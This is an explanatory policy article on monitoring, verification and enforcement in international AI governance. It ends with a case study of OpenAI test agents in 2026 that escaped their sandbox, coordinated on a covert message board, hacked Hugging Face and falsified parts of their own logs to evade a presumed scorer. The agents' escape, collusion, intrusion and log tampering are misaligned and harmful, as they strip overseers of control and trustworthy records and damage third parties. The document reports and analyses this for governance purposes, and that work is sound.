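# Monitoring, verification and enforcement of compliance in global AI governance

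## The three functions, and why changing AI systems make them hard

Global AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions that governments, companies and international organisations use to try to influence, across borders, how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of principles. The most widely endorsed come from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Finding out whether anyone follows such principles, and acting when they do not, requires three functions. Monitoring is watching what happens, verification is judging whether it matches the rule, and enforcement is responding to breaches. Compliance is conduct that matches an agreed rule, whether the rule binds a state, a company or a single AI system.

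The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) names monitoring, verification and enforcement of compliance as key tasks for a global framework. The Council, a nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, wrote this concept note with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, after expert workshops in Paris and Geneva in June 2023. According to the note, the difficulties change throughout an AI system's lifecycle, from training to retirement. Because a new global body would take time to create, the note also proposes building on respected existing institutions, beginning with whatever they can take on immediately.

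### The Carnegie Council and IEEE proposal

The proposal has five components. A neutral technical organisation would identify the most widely accepted laws, best practices and standards. A Global AI Observatory would publish standardised reports on AI systems in use, as close to real time as possible, so that governments could coordinate before serious harm occurred. A "normative governance capability" would promote compliance with global standards and hold limited enforcement powers. Assessors would certify systems using a common toolbox, without involvement from companies that develop AI. Engineers would keep developing free software or hardware tools for audit and transparency, which the drafters called "regulation in a box".

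The observatory would monitor, the assessors would verify and the normative body would enforce. The technical organisation would decide which standards count, and the tools would serve everyone. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that only the component with enforcement powers requires an international treaty. The others can start under soft law, meaning norms, codes and standards without legal force.

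The observatory would keep four registries. The first would list adverse incidents. The second would list new and anticipated applications, so that regulators could address possible harm before a system goes into use. The third would track the history of individual systems, including their tests, their updates and the experience of states that had deployed them, mainly for countries that cannot afford their own evaluations. The fourth would record where data, code and models came from.

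The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) also suggests a "technology passport", a document that would stay with a system and collect stamps showing that expert reviewers had checked it against set criteria. Reviewers would add a stamp, for example, when the system takes in new data, connects to other systems, gets a new purpose or goes out of service. The passport is the proposal's most direct answer to the lifecycle problem, but the paper does not settle who would notice that a stamp was due or what would happen to a system without one. It concedes that its framework "begs countless questions" about implementation, neutrality and the settling of disputes.

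### What separates the functions

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about AI systems, incidents and developers (the companies or bodies that train AI models), without judging whether anyone has kept a rule. The monitor can work with rough evidence, such as company declarations, incident reports, chip purchases and tips from employees. It needs little power beyond a right to receive reports, and not even that for public information. Monitoring usually fails because information is missing and nobody notices, or because those who notice cannot fill the gap. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an example from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their yearly consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing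 countries that could not report without technical help.

Verification is the narrower task of judging whether a party has met a stated claim or obligation, using evidence that the party does not wholly control. The obligation must be precise enough to test, and the verifier needs access to premises, records or the AI model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The report takes into account that governments might spend billions of dollars trying to evade these mechanisms.

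Chayes and Chayes described a case that shows why it matters who controls the evidence. In the 1980s the United States wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, which conscientiously checked every proposed test against intricate internal rules. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the design limits that made the tests lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A developer that tests its own model and reports that the model passed is in much the same position. Its tests may be excellent, but they are not verification in the sense used here.

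Enforcement covers the consequences that follow a finding of breach, from public naming to fines, withdrawal from a market, or loss of trade and supplies. It requires power over something the violator values, and evidence that can persuade those who must share the burden of acting. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator who expects to gain more from evasion than it would lose from the consequences. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts how Iklé later distinguished measures that merely restore the earlier military balance from measures that punish. Under restoration alone, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", a violator can gain from cheating but loses nothing if caught.

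Each function can exist without the others. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed registration as the first step towards understanding these models, and a registry gives a government a list of who has built what without a judgement on any of them. A laboratory that tests a model once and then closes the file has verified without monitoring. Knowledge can also go without consequence. Between the world wars American officials knew of, or suspected, some Japanese breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. The opposite happens too. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases that it took to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and did so independently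 of any GATT action. Both cases come from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*

### One model from training to retirement

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than from instructions that engineers wrote. In a training run, which can last weeks or months, many chips process enormous quantities of data and gradually adjust the weights. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original compute.

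Suppose a company trains a model called Tern in a country that has signed an agreement on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training occupies thousands of chips for three months. Outsiders have their best chance of noticing the project during this period, because data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. A rule with a compute threshold would also apply at this point. But outsiders have little chance of learning what Tern will be able to do, since its developer does not know either.

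The company then fine-tunes Tern to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Each round produces slightly different weights. Before any customer sees the model, staff use it to write code and run experiments. The observatory in the 2023 framework would report on systems "released and deployed", so it could easily miss a model at this stage. The Carnegie Council's later idea of a declaration portal, where states and companies would disclose AI developments as well as deployments, comes closer to covering such a model.

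On release, an external evaluator tests version 1.0 of Tern and issues a certificate. Six weeks later the company releases version 1.1, which answers chemistry questions better and refuses less often. A customer then connects Tern to a web browser, a program that runs code and an email account. The weights have not changed, but Tern can now take actions as well as answer questions. Later the weights are published or stolen, and a group in another country fine-tunes a copy to remove the refusals. The copies keep working after the company shuts Tern down.

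| Stage | What monitoring needs | What verification needs | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Declarations of large runs; data on chips and electricity | Evidence of compute from outside the developer, such as site visits | Control over chip supply, or authority to stop a run |
| Fine-tuning and testing | Notice of safety tests and their results | Access for external evaluators, under conditions the developer does not choose | Authority to demand changes before wider use |
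| Internal use | Reports of internal deployment; a safe channel for whistleblowers | Usage logs and interviews on the developer's premises | Authority over a system that is not yet on any market |
| Release | A registry entry naming the version and its purpose | Tests of the exact version that customers will get | Power to refuse or withdraw market access |
| Update | Notice of changes, with a test for which ones count | Comparison with the certified version; fresh tests where the change matters | Power to order a return to the earlier version |
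| Connection to tools | Reports from the businesses that make the connection | Tests of the whole system, including its tools and permissions | Reach over the customer as well as the developer |
| Copying of weights | A watch on websites that host models; reports of theft | A way to trace a copy to its origin, even after changes | Cooperation among many states, since no recall reaches every copy |
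| Retirement | A record of remaining copies and users | Proof that the service has ended and that the records survive | Duties that outlast the product |

The certificate for version 1.0 can become outdated in more than one way. Version 1.1 replaced the model that the evaluator had tested, and the certificate does not cover Tern's use with an email account, which the evaluator did not test. People may also learn more about an unchanged model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compared tests of AI with the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, but noted that AI models change after deployment because developers update them and users discover new capabilities. Even when issued, a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it. Wallach and colleagues observed in 2023 that benchmarks for AI were neither fully established nor reliable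 on key questions of responsible behaviour, and that most certification programmes did not publish their criteria.

An evaluator can easily solve part of this by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that is different if even one weight changes, and printing it on the certificate. Anyone with access to the weights in use can then check whether they are the ones the evaluator tested. But a changed hash doesn't show whether the model got a trivial correction or a dangerous new skill, and the hash stays the same when a customer gives the model a new tool.

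The passport would deal with this by repeating the review whenever something important happens. Verification would then depend on monitoring, because reviewers must first learn of the event, and the party best placed to tell them is the one that would have to pause and wait for approval. The scheme also needs a threshold for which changes require review. A low threshold would overwhelm reviewers with weekly updates, while a high one would let a model change substantially through small steps that never trigger a review. The scheme has no obvious answer for stolen or published weights, since no particular party would be responsible for getting them reviewed.

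### Who is under the rule

A rule about AI can apply to a state, a developer or a particular version of a system, and evidence about one is of little use in judging whether the others comply.

Treaties bind states, which is enough for some subjects. Chayes and Chayes gave the example of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, since only states test nuclear weapons and any state can refrain. Under a pollution treaty, by contrast, a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to pass laws, write regulations and run an effective inspectorate, because the emissions come from power stations and drivers. It may count as compliant once it has taken the formal steps, even if emissions hardly change. An AI treaty would be closer to the pollution case because companies build most frontier AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack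 and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of this arrangement called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify states and leave them to supervise firms.

Rules for developers cover conduct and organisation, such as whether a company tests before release, reports incidents and protects its model weights. Verifiers would examine records, interview staff and watch procedures. Conduct is an imperfect guide to the model itself, since a careful company can still release a bad model and a careless one may avoid doing so by luck. Rules for system versions apply directly to the thing that might do harm, but they need a test for when a changed model counts as a new one. EU law has its own test for modified models. An international agreement would need one that rival governments interpret in the same way.

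Enforcement also has to match the subject. Trade measures put pressure on a government, fines penalize a company, and market withdrawal removes a particular version. If Tern 1.1 fails a test that the agreement requires, but the state has passed the right law and its regulator is already investigating, trade sanctions would punish a government that has done its job.

### Why states keep or break their commitments

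How much weight each function deserves depends in part on how often states deliberately cheat on treaties, which was disputed long before modern AI. Chayes and Chayes thought such cheating was rare, but admitted that nobody can prove this with statistics. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption was that states generally tend to comply, and they gave three reasons for it. Governments help to write the treaties they sign, officials follow standing rules because reopening every decision takes time and effort, and states feel bound by law much as people do.

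In their account, apparent breaches mostly have other causes. Treaty language leaves room for reasonable parties to disagree. Some governments lack the money, skills or regulators to deliver what they promised. Large social and economic changes also take time, so a country still in transition can look as if it has failed to comply. Their remedies are clearer rules, assistance, openness and continued negotiation. They compared a treaty to a highway speed limit, where the police tolerate drivers slightly over the limit and try to contain the rest. Even arms control worked this way at times. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the country's periphery. The United States pressed the matter for years and tied it to future agreements, but never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty.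 The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the good record of compliance but doubted that it proved much. In their analogy, a school board member counts the mistakes of two orchestras, finds few in either, and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. In the same way, states may mainly sign treaties that require little of them. Downs and his colleagues called the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

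They tested the idea on a model of two countries, each with tariffs of 100 percent, that agree to equal cuts. A country that cheats gains an amount *g* once. The other side then abandons the treaty for *n* periods, and in each of them the cheat loses the treaty's benefit, *b*. Future losses count for less than present gains, by a discount factor *d* per period. The treaty therefore holds only if

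*g* ≤ *b* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ)

As the promised cuts deepen, the temptation *g* grows faster than the benefit *b*. With *d* at 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Permanent punishment raises the bracket to 19 but still cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

Their historical evidence fits the model fairly well. SALT II, an arms agreement of the 1970s, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The creation of the World Trade Organization deepened trade rules and also strengthened enforcement, by making approval of retaliation automatic unless members unanimously rejected it. They listed as exceptions the treaties that made deep cuts to nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War without provisions for punishment. They suspected that the collapse of the Soviet system explained these cuts better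 than the treaties did, which is plausible but hard to test.

Both camps have cited oil tankers. From 1954 an international maritime body limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with modest results, because hardly anyone could check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 the rule changed to require new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil and ballast water apart, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes emphasized that authorities could easily check the new rule. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right, but the case is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. A ballast tank stays in the hull for the life of the ship, so the result of a single inspection stays useful for a long time. Nothing in a model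 is fixed in that way. The nearest equivalent is the hardware on which it runs, which is one reason proposals for checking AI agreements often start with chips and compute.

Applied to AI, the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes would put most of the effort into monitoring and helping parties comply, through shared definitions of a new version, laboratories for countries that have none, and a forum where parties can settle what a rule means when the technology changes. Verification would mainly serve to diagnose problems. Many treaties already place technical matters in annexes that the parties can alter by vote, and an AI agreement would almost certainly need something similar. On the opposing view of Downs and colleagues, these measures are adequate for shallow commitments, such as reporting incidents or registering models, but not for deep ones, such as a ceiling on training runs. *Verifying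 International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since a state that held back alone could be left at a strategic disadvantage. Downs and colleagues expect agreements to fail in this situation if violations go unpunished. They may even understate the difficulty, because they assume that a cheating government cares about the future. A government that expected a few months of secret training to bring a lasting lead would have little reason to fear punishment afterwards.

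The two views also lead to different first responses when a state fails to comply. Suppose a state's largest developer has released an update without the required retest. The company may have read the rule as exempting small changes, the national regulator may have had no one able to run the test, or both may have hoped that nobody would notice. The violation looks the same in each case, so a verifier who reports only that the retest is missing leaves the other parties to guess whether to clarify the rule, provide technical help or impose sanctions.

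## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: who was watching

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks on a computer. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The model that drove most of the attack existed only inside OpenAI, at the internal-use stage, where outsiders have little chance of noticing anything. The case is unusually well documented, though, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside evaluator have all published accounts of it.

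### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. Many had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Stuck agents began to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and then found a way through that service to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details exposed on the public web and previously unknown security flaws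 to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy some private data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

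The investigation also changed the account of why the agents did it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were intent on obtaining the test's solutions. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed an automated scorer would read their logs and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

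The same belief led agents to try to falsify their own logs. They succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. Any monitor that relies on a developer's logs would therefore need a second record that the AI system cannot alter.

### Who learned what, and when

Nearly all the evidence about events inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and Fortune (2026) described the 23-page report it published in late July. Most of the public record of what governments knew comes from officials who talked to reporters, as in CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* and The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Later disclosures came through outside researchers, whose work is covered in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe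 de OpenAI* (2026), and through a lawsuit, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first public mention of the message board.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what | From whom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Its own observation | OpenAI |
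| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the ExploitGym agents and their message board; on-call staff let the test run on | A monitoring tool | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders found a serious compromise of the software service | An alert after the service crashed | OpenAI |
| 6 July | JFrog, which makes the service's software, learned of a security flaw | OpenAI | OpenAI |
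| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose agent | Hugging Face | KQED |
| 20 July | Both companies learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Each other | OpenAI |
| By 21 July | The European Commission learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI, in private | The Indian Express |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI | OpenAI |
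| By 23 July | Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing | Not disclosed | CNA |
| 5 August | The public learned of the message board | OpenAI, at a security conference | Fortune |
| 26 August | The public learned of the warnings in May and June | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Early September | The public learned that agents had also taken over pages of a German website | Four outside researchers | ABC Color |
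| By 16 November | California's attorney general learned of more than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI | IBTimes UK |

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on the alert of 27 June, the most telling of them, because responders understood that day that agents were using a message board. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's teams repaired the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new board. An outside body that depended on company reports would probably have heard nothing in June, because the people who could have reported the activity did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

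On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. A monitor that took reports from both victims and developers might have linked the breach to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had also told it about the trouble in early July.

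OpenAI did not give the first public account of the German case. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a collaborative site for developers, and used it to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers attributed the edits to 3,103 agents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI firms often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

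Monitoring that starts at release would have missed the model at the centre of the break-in. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model" and a week later corrected this to an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, so the Carnegie Council's proposed observatory would never have listed it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to grow, because developers will usually be the first users of their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* raises the same concern about internal deployment.

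### An investigation on the developer's terms

METR's report is the closest thing to an outside check on the incident. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after METR had noted gaps. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed because there was too much material for three people to read. METR's AI agents did much of the reading, and METR described them as often unreliable.

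OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's response. The company could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledged that this affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, but stood by its findings.

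There is some independent evidence for the facts about the agents, but little for those about the company. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of when its staff knew of the danger and whether they acted reasonably. METR also had no rule to judge the company against, so its work, however careful, falls short of verification. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

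### Which laws required a report

The three laws that now matter most for reporting incidents of this kind differ more in what triggers a report than in how soon it is due.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
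| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not apply. One of its deputy directors told state lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

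In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the break-in fell into that fourth category and were unsure. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking skills on a set task, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. They found the risk condition hardest to meet. On deception, they noted that nobody outside yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's finding about falsified logs, sixteen days after the hearing, strengthens the case for deception. But that finding took an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law is that the duty to report arises only after a developer knows the facts that the report is meant to uncover.

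A short reporting deadline gives early warning only if the law also covers near misses. If the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, even New York's 72 hours would have expired after the company's public statement. If the definition of a reportable incident had covered the events of 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and California's would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. New York's law and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, copy California's definition, so neither would have given early warning.

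*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the European reporting duty covered the incident but warns that it may not cover future ones. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before the news became public. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act began only on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). It has since sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The case of the German website is less reassuring, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after the researchers had found it. On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to give the date.

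Outside Europe, governments learned only what OpenAI chose to tell them or what they could get out of it. The company told reporters it had been in touch with law enforcement. MeriTalk reported that on 30 July a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation and a review of reporting mechanisms. Fifteen US states jointly demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No treaty obliged the United States to notify any other government, although California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

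### California turns to older law

Unable to use SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on general powers. He opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The suit alleges misleading statements about safe testing, under consumer-protection law, and public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community. OpenAI's spokesman said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

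California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state still knows little about most of them. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

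The suit seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each admitted loss of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe about $400,000 in total. That is a trivial sum for the company, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's request for an order governing how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more.

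### The call for an international registry

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they also wanted developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

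Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The signatories conceded part of this. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". OpenAI's account also gives LeCun some support, since many test environments shared one set of credentials by design and staff let a suspicious test continue. But the agents also found previously unknown security flaws, which ordinary good practice would not have removed.

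The dispute matters less for the registry than it might seem. On 30 July Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. This was a plain engineering failure, and other laboratories can check for the same fault once they hear of it. LeCun's view is a stronger argument against permanently isolating frontier models, which would slow research at every laboratory to prevent mistakes that better security might avoid.

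### What a global monitor would need

A global monitor would first need a definition of an incident that applies before anyone is hurt. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests that developers write a safety argument before public deployment, and that any event weakening a claim in it count as an incident. The developer would then have 24 hours to notify a government agency. Applied literally, this definition would also have missed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never planned to deploy the main model publicly. It would work well if extended to internal testing. A claim that agents under test cannot reach the internet would have failed in late May, and no one would have had to decide whether the agents were being deceptive. Arnold and Llerena's alternative is to report any event that is unexpected, indicates advanced capability in a dangerous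 field or exposes a security failure. Regulators would have to refine this broader definition as they learned which reports were useful.

The duty to report would have to come from national law, because an international body has no direct authority over companies. States could promise each other to impose it and to pass the reports on. Without such a duty, existing registries record what is already public. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, and the AI Incident Database built its entry from press coverage and company statements. OpenAI did publish a disclosure framework on 16 September, in which it promised to lean towards openness when an event's significance is uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has also asked the state to strengthen the law. A voluntary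 system still penalises disclosure, because a company that reports an incident gets more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Reports should also come from victims, which SB 53 already allows, since the text reproduced by Counsel Stack opens the reporting channel to members of the public.

Confidentiality protects more than trade secrets. When OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw on 6 July, publishing the same information would have helped attackers before a fix was ready. A registry could therefore receive full reports in private and publish shorter versions later, which fits the scientists' request for a registry that eventually becomes public. Secrecy can also go too far. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use, even with the federal government. They consider the AI Act a better model because it lets the Commission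 exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under agreed terms.

The hardest requirement is staff who can check a report. SB 53 requires a developer to report the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved and a short plain statement. A report that short on the Hugging Face case could have been accurate and still have repeated OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motives, which METR later revised. Finding the better explanation took three specialists, a large computing budget and raw transcripts that the company could have withheld. An international monitor would need comparable people and a right of access that does not depend on an invitation. Governments may resist giving foreign inspectors that right over their leading companies. The monitor would then have to rely on national agencies, and most countries do not yet have one that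 could do the checking.

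## The UN panel, reporting schemes, standards bodies and testing institutes

The scientists who called for an incident registry in October 2026 wanted a new international body, although several existing ones already publish assessments, collect incident reports, write standards or test AI models. Of these, only the European Union, which can enforce its own AI Act, can order a developer to hand over information. Among the others, those that can check a developer's claims need its consent, and the heaviest penalty any of them can impose is withdrawing a certificate that the developer chose to apply for.

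| Body | What it can require | What it can check | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | Published research | Describe the problem, without prescribing policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nothing | Nothing | Mention it in a summary |
| OECD incident monitor | Nothing | Little beyond press coverage | Nothing |
| G7 reporting framework | Nothing; companies volunteer answers | Nothing | Nothing, though outsiders can see who did not answer |
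| Council of Europe AI convention | Reports from governments that have joined | Those reports, in discussion | Negotiation among the parties |
| UNESCO | Periodic reports from governments | Nothing | Nothing |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Nothing about AI systems | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private auditors applying the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of companies that apply | Management procedures | Suspend or withdraw the certificate |
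| Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers agree to give access | Capabilities and safety controls, by testing | Tell the developer; publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; developers agree to give access | Capabilities and security, by testing | Tell the developer; publish |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly created two bodies specifically for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

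The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they write one report synthesising existing research, and they can add shorter thematic briefs. The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can explain how well a safety measure works but cannot tell governments to adopt it. Companies and governments do not have to answer the Panel's questions.

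The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safety measures cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the finding most directly relevant to compliance, that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist but hardly anyone tests whether they work. Many developing countries also depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit.

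The Panel can move faster than its yearly schedule suggests. By September it had published a brief describing the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the Panel has no right to see the raw transcripts that METR's investigators read at OpenAI's offices, so its brief could add expert judgement to the published evidence but could not test OpenAI's version of events.

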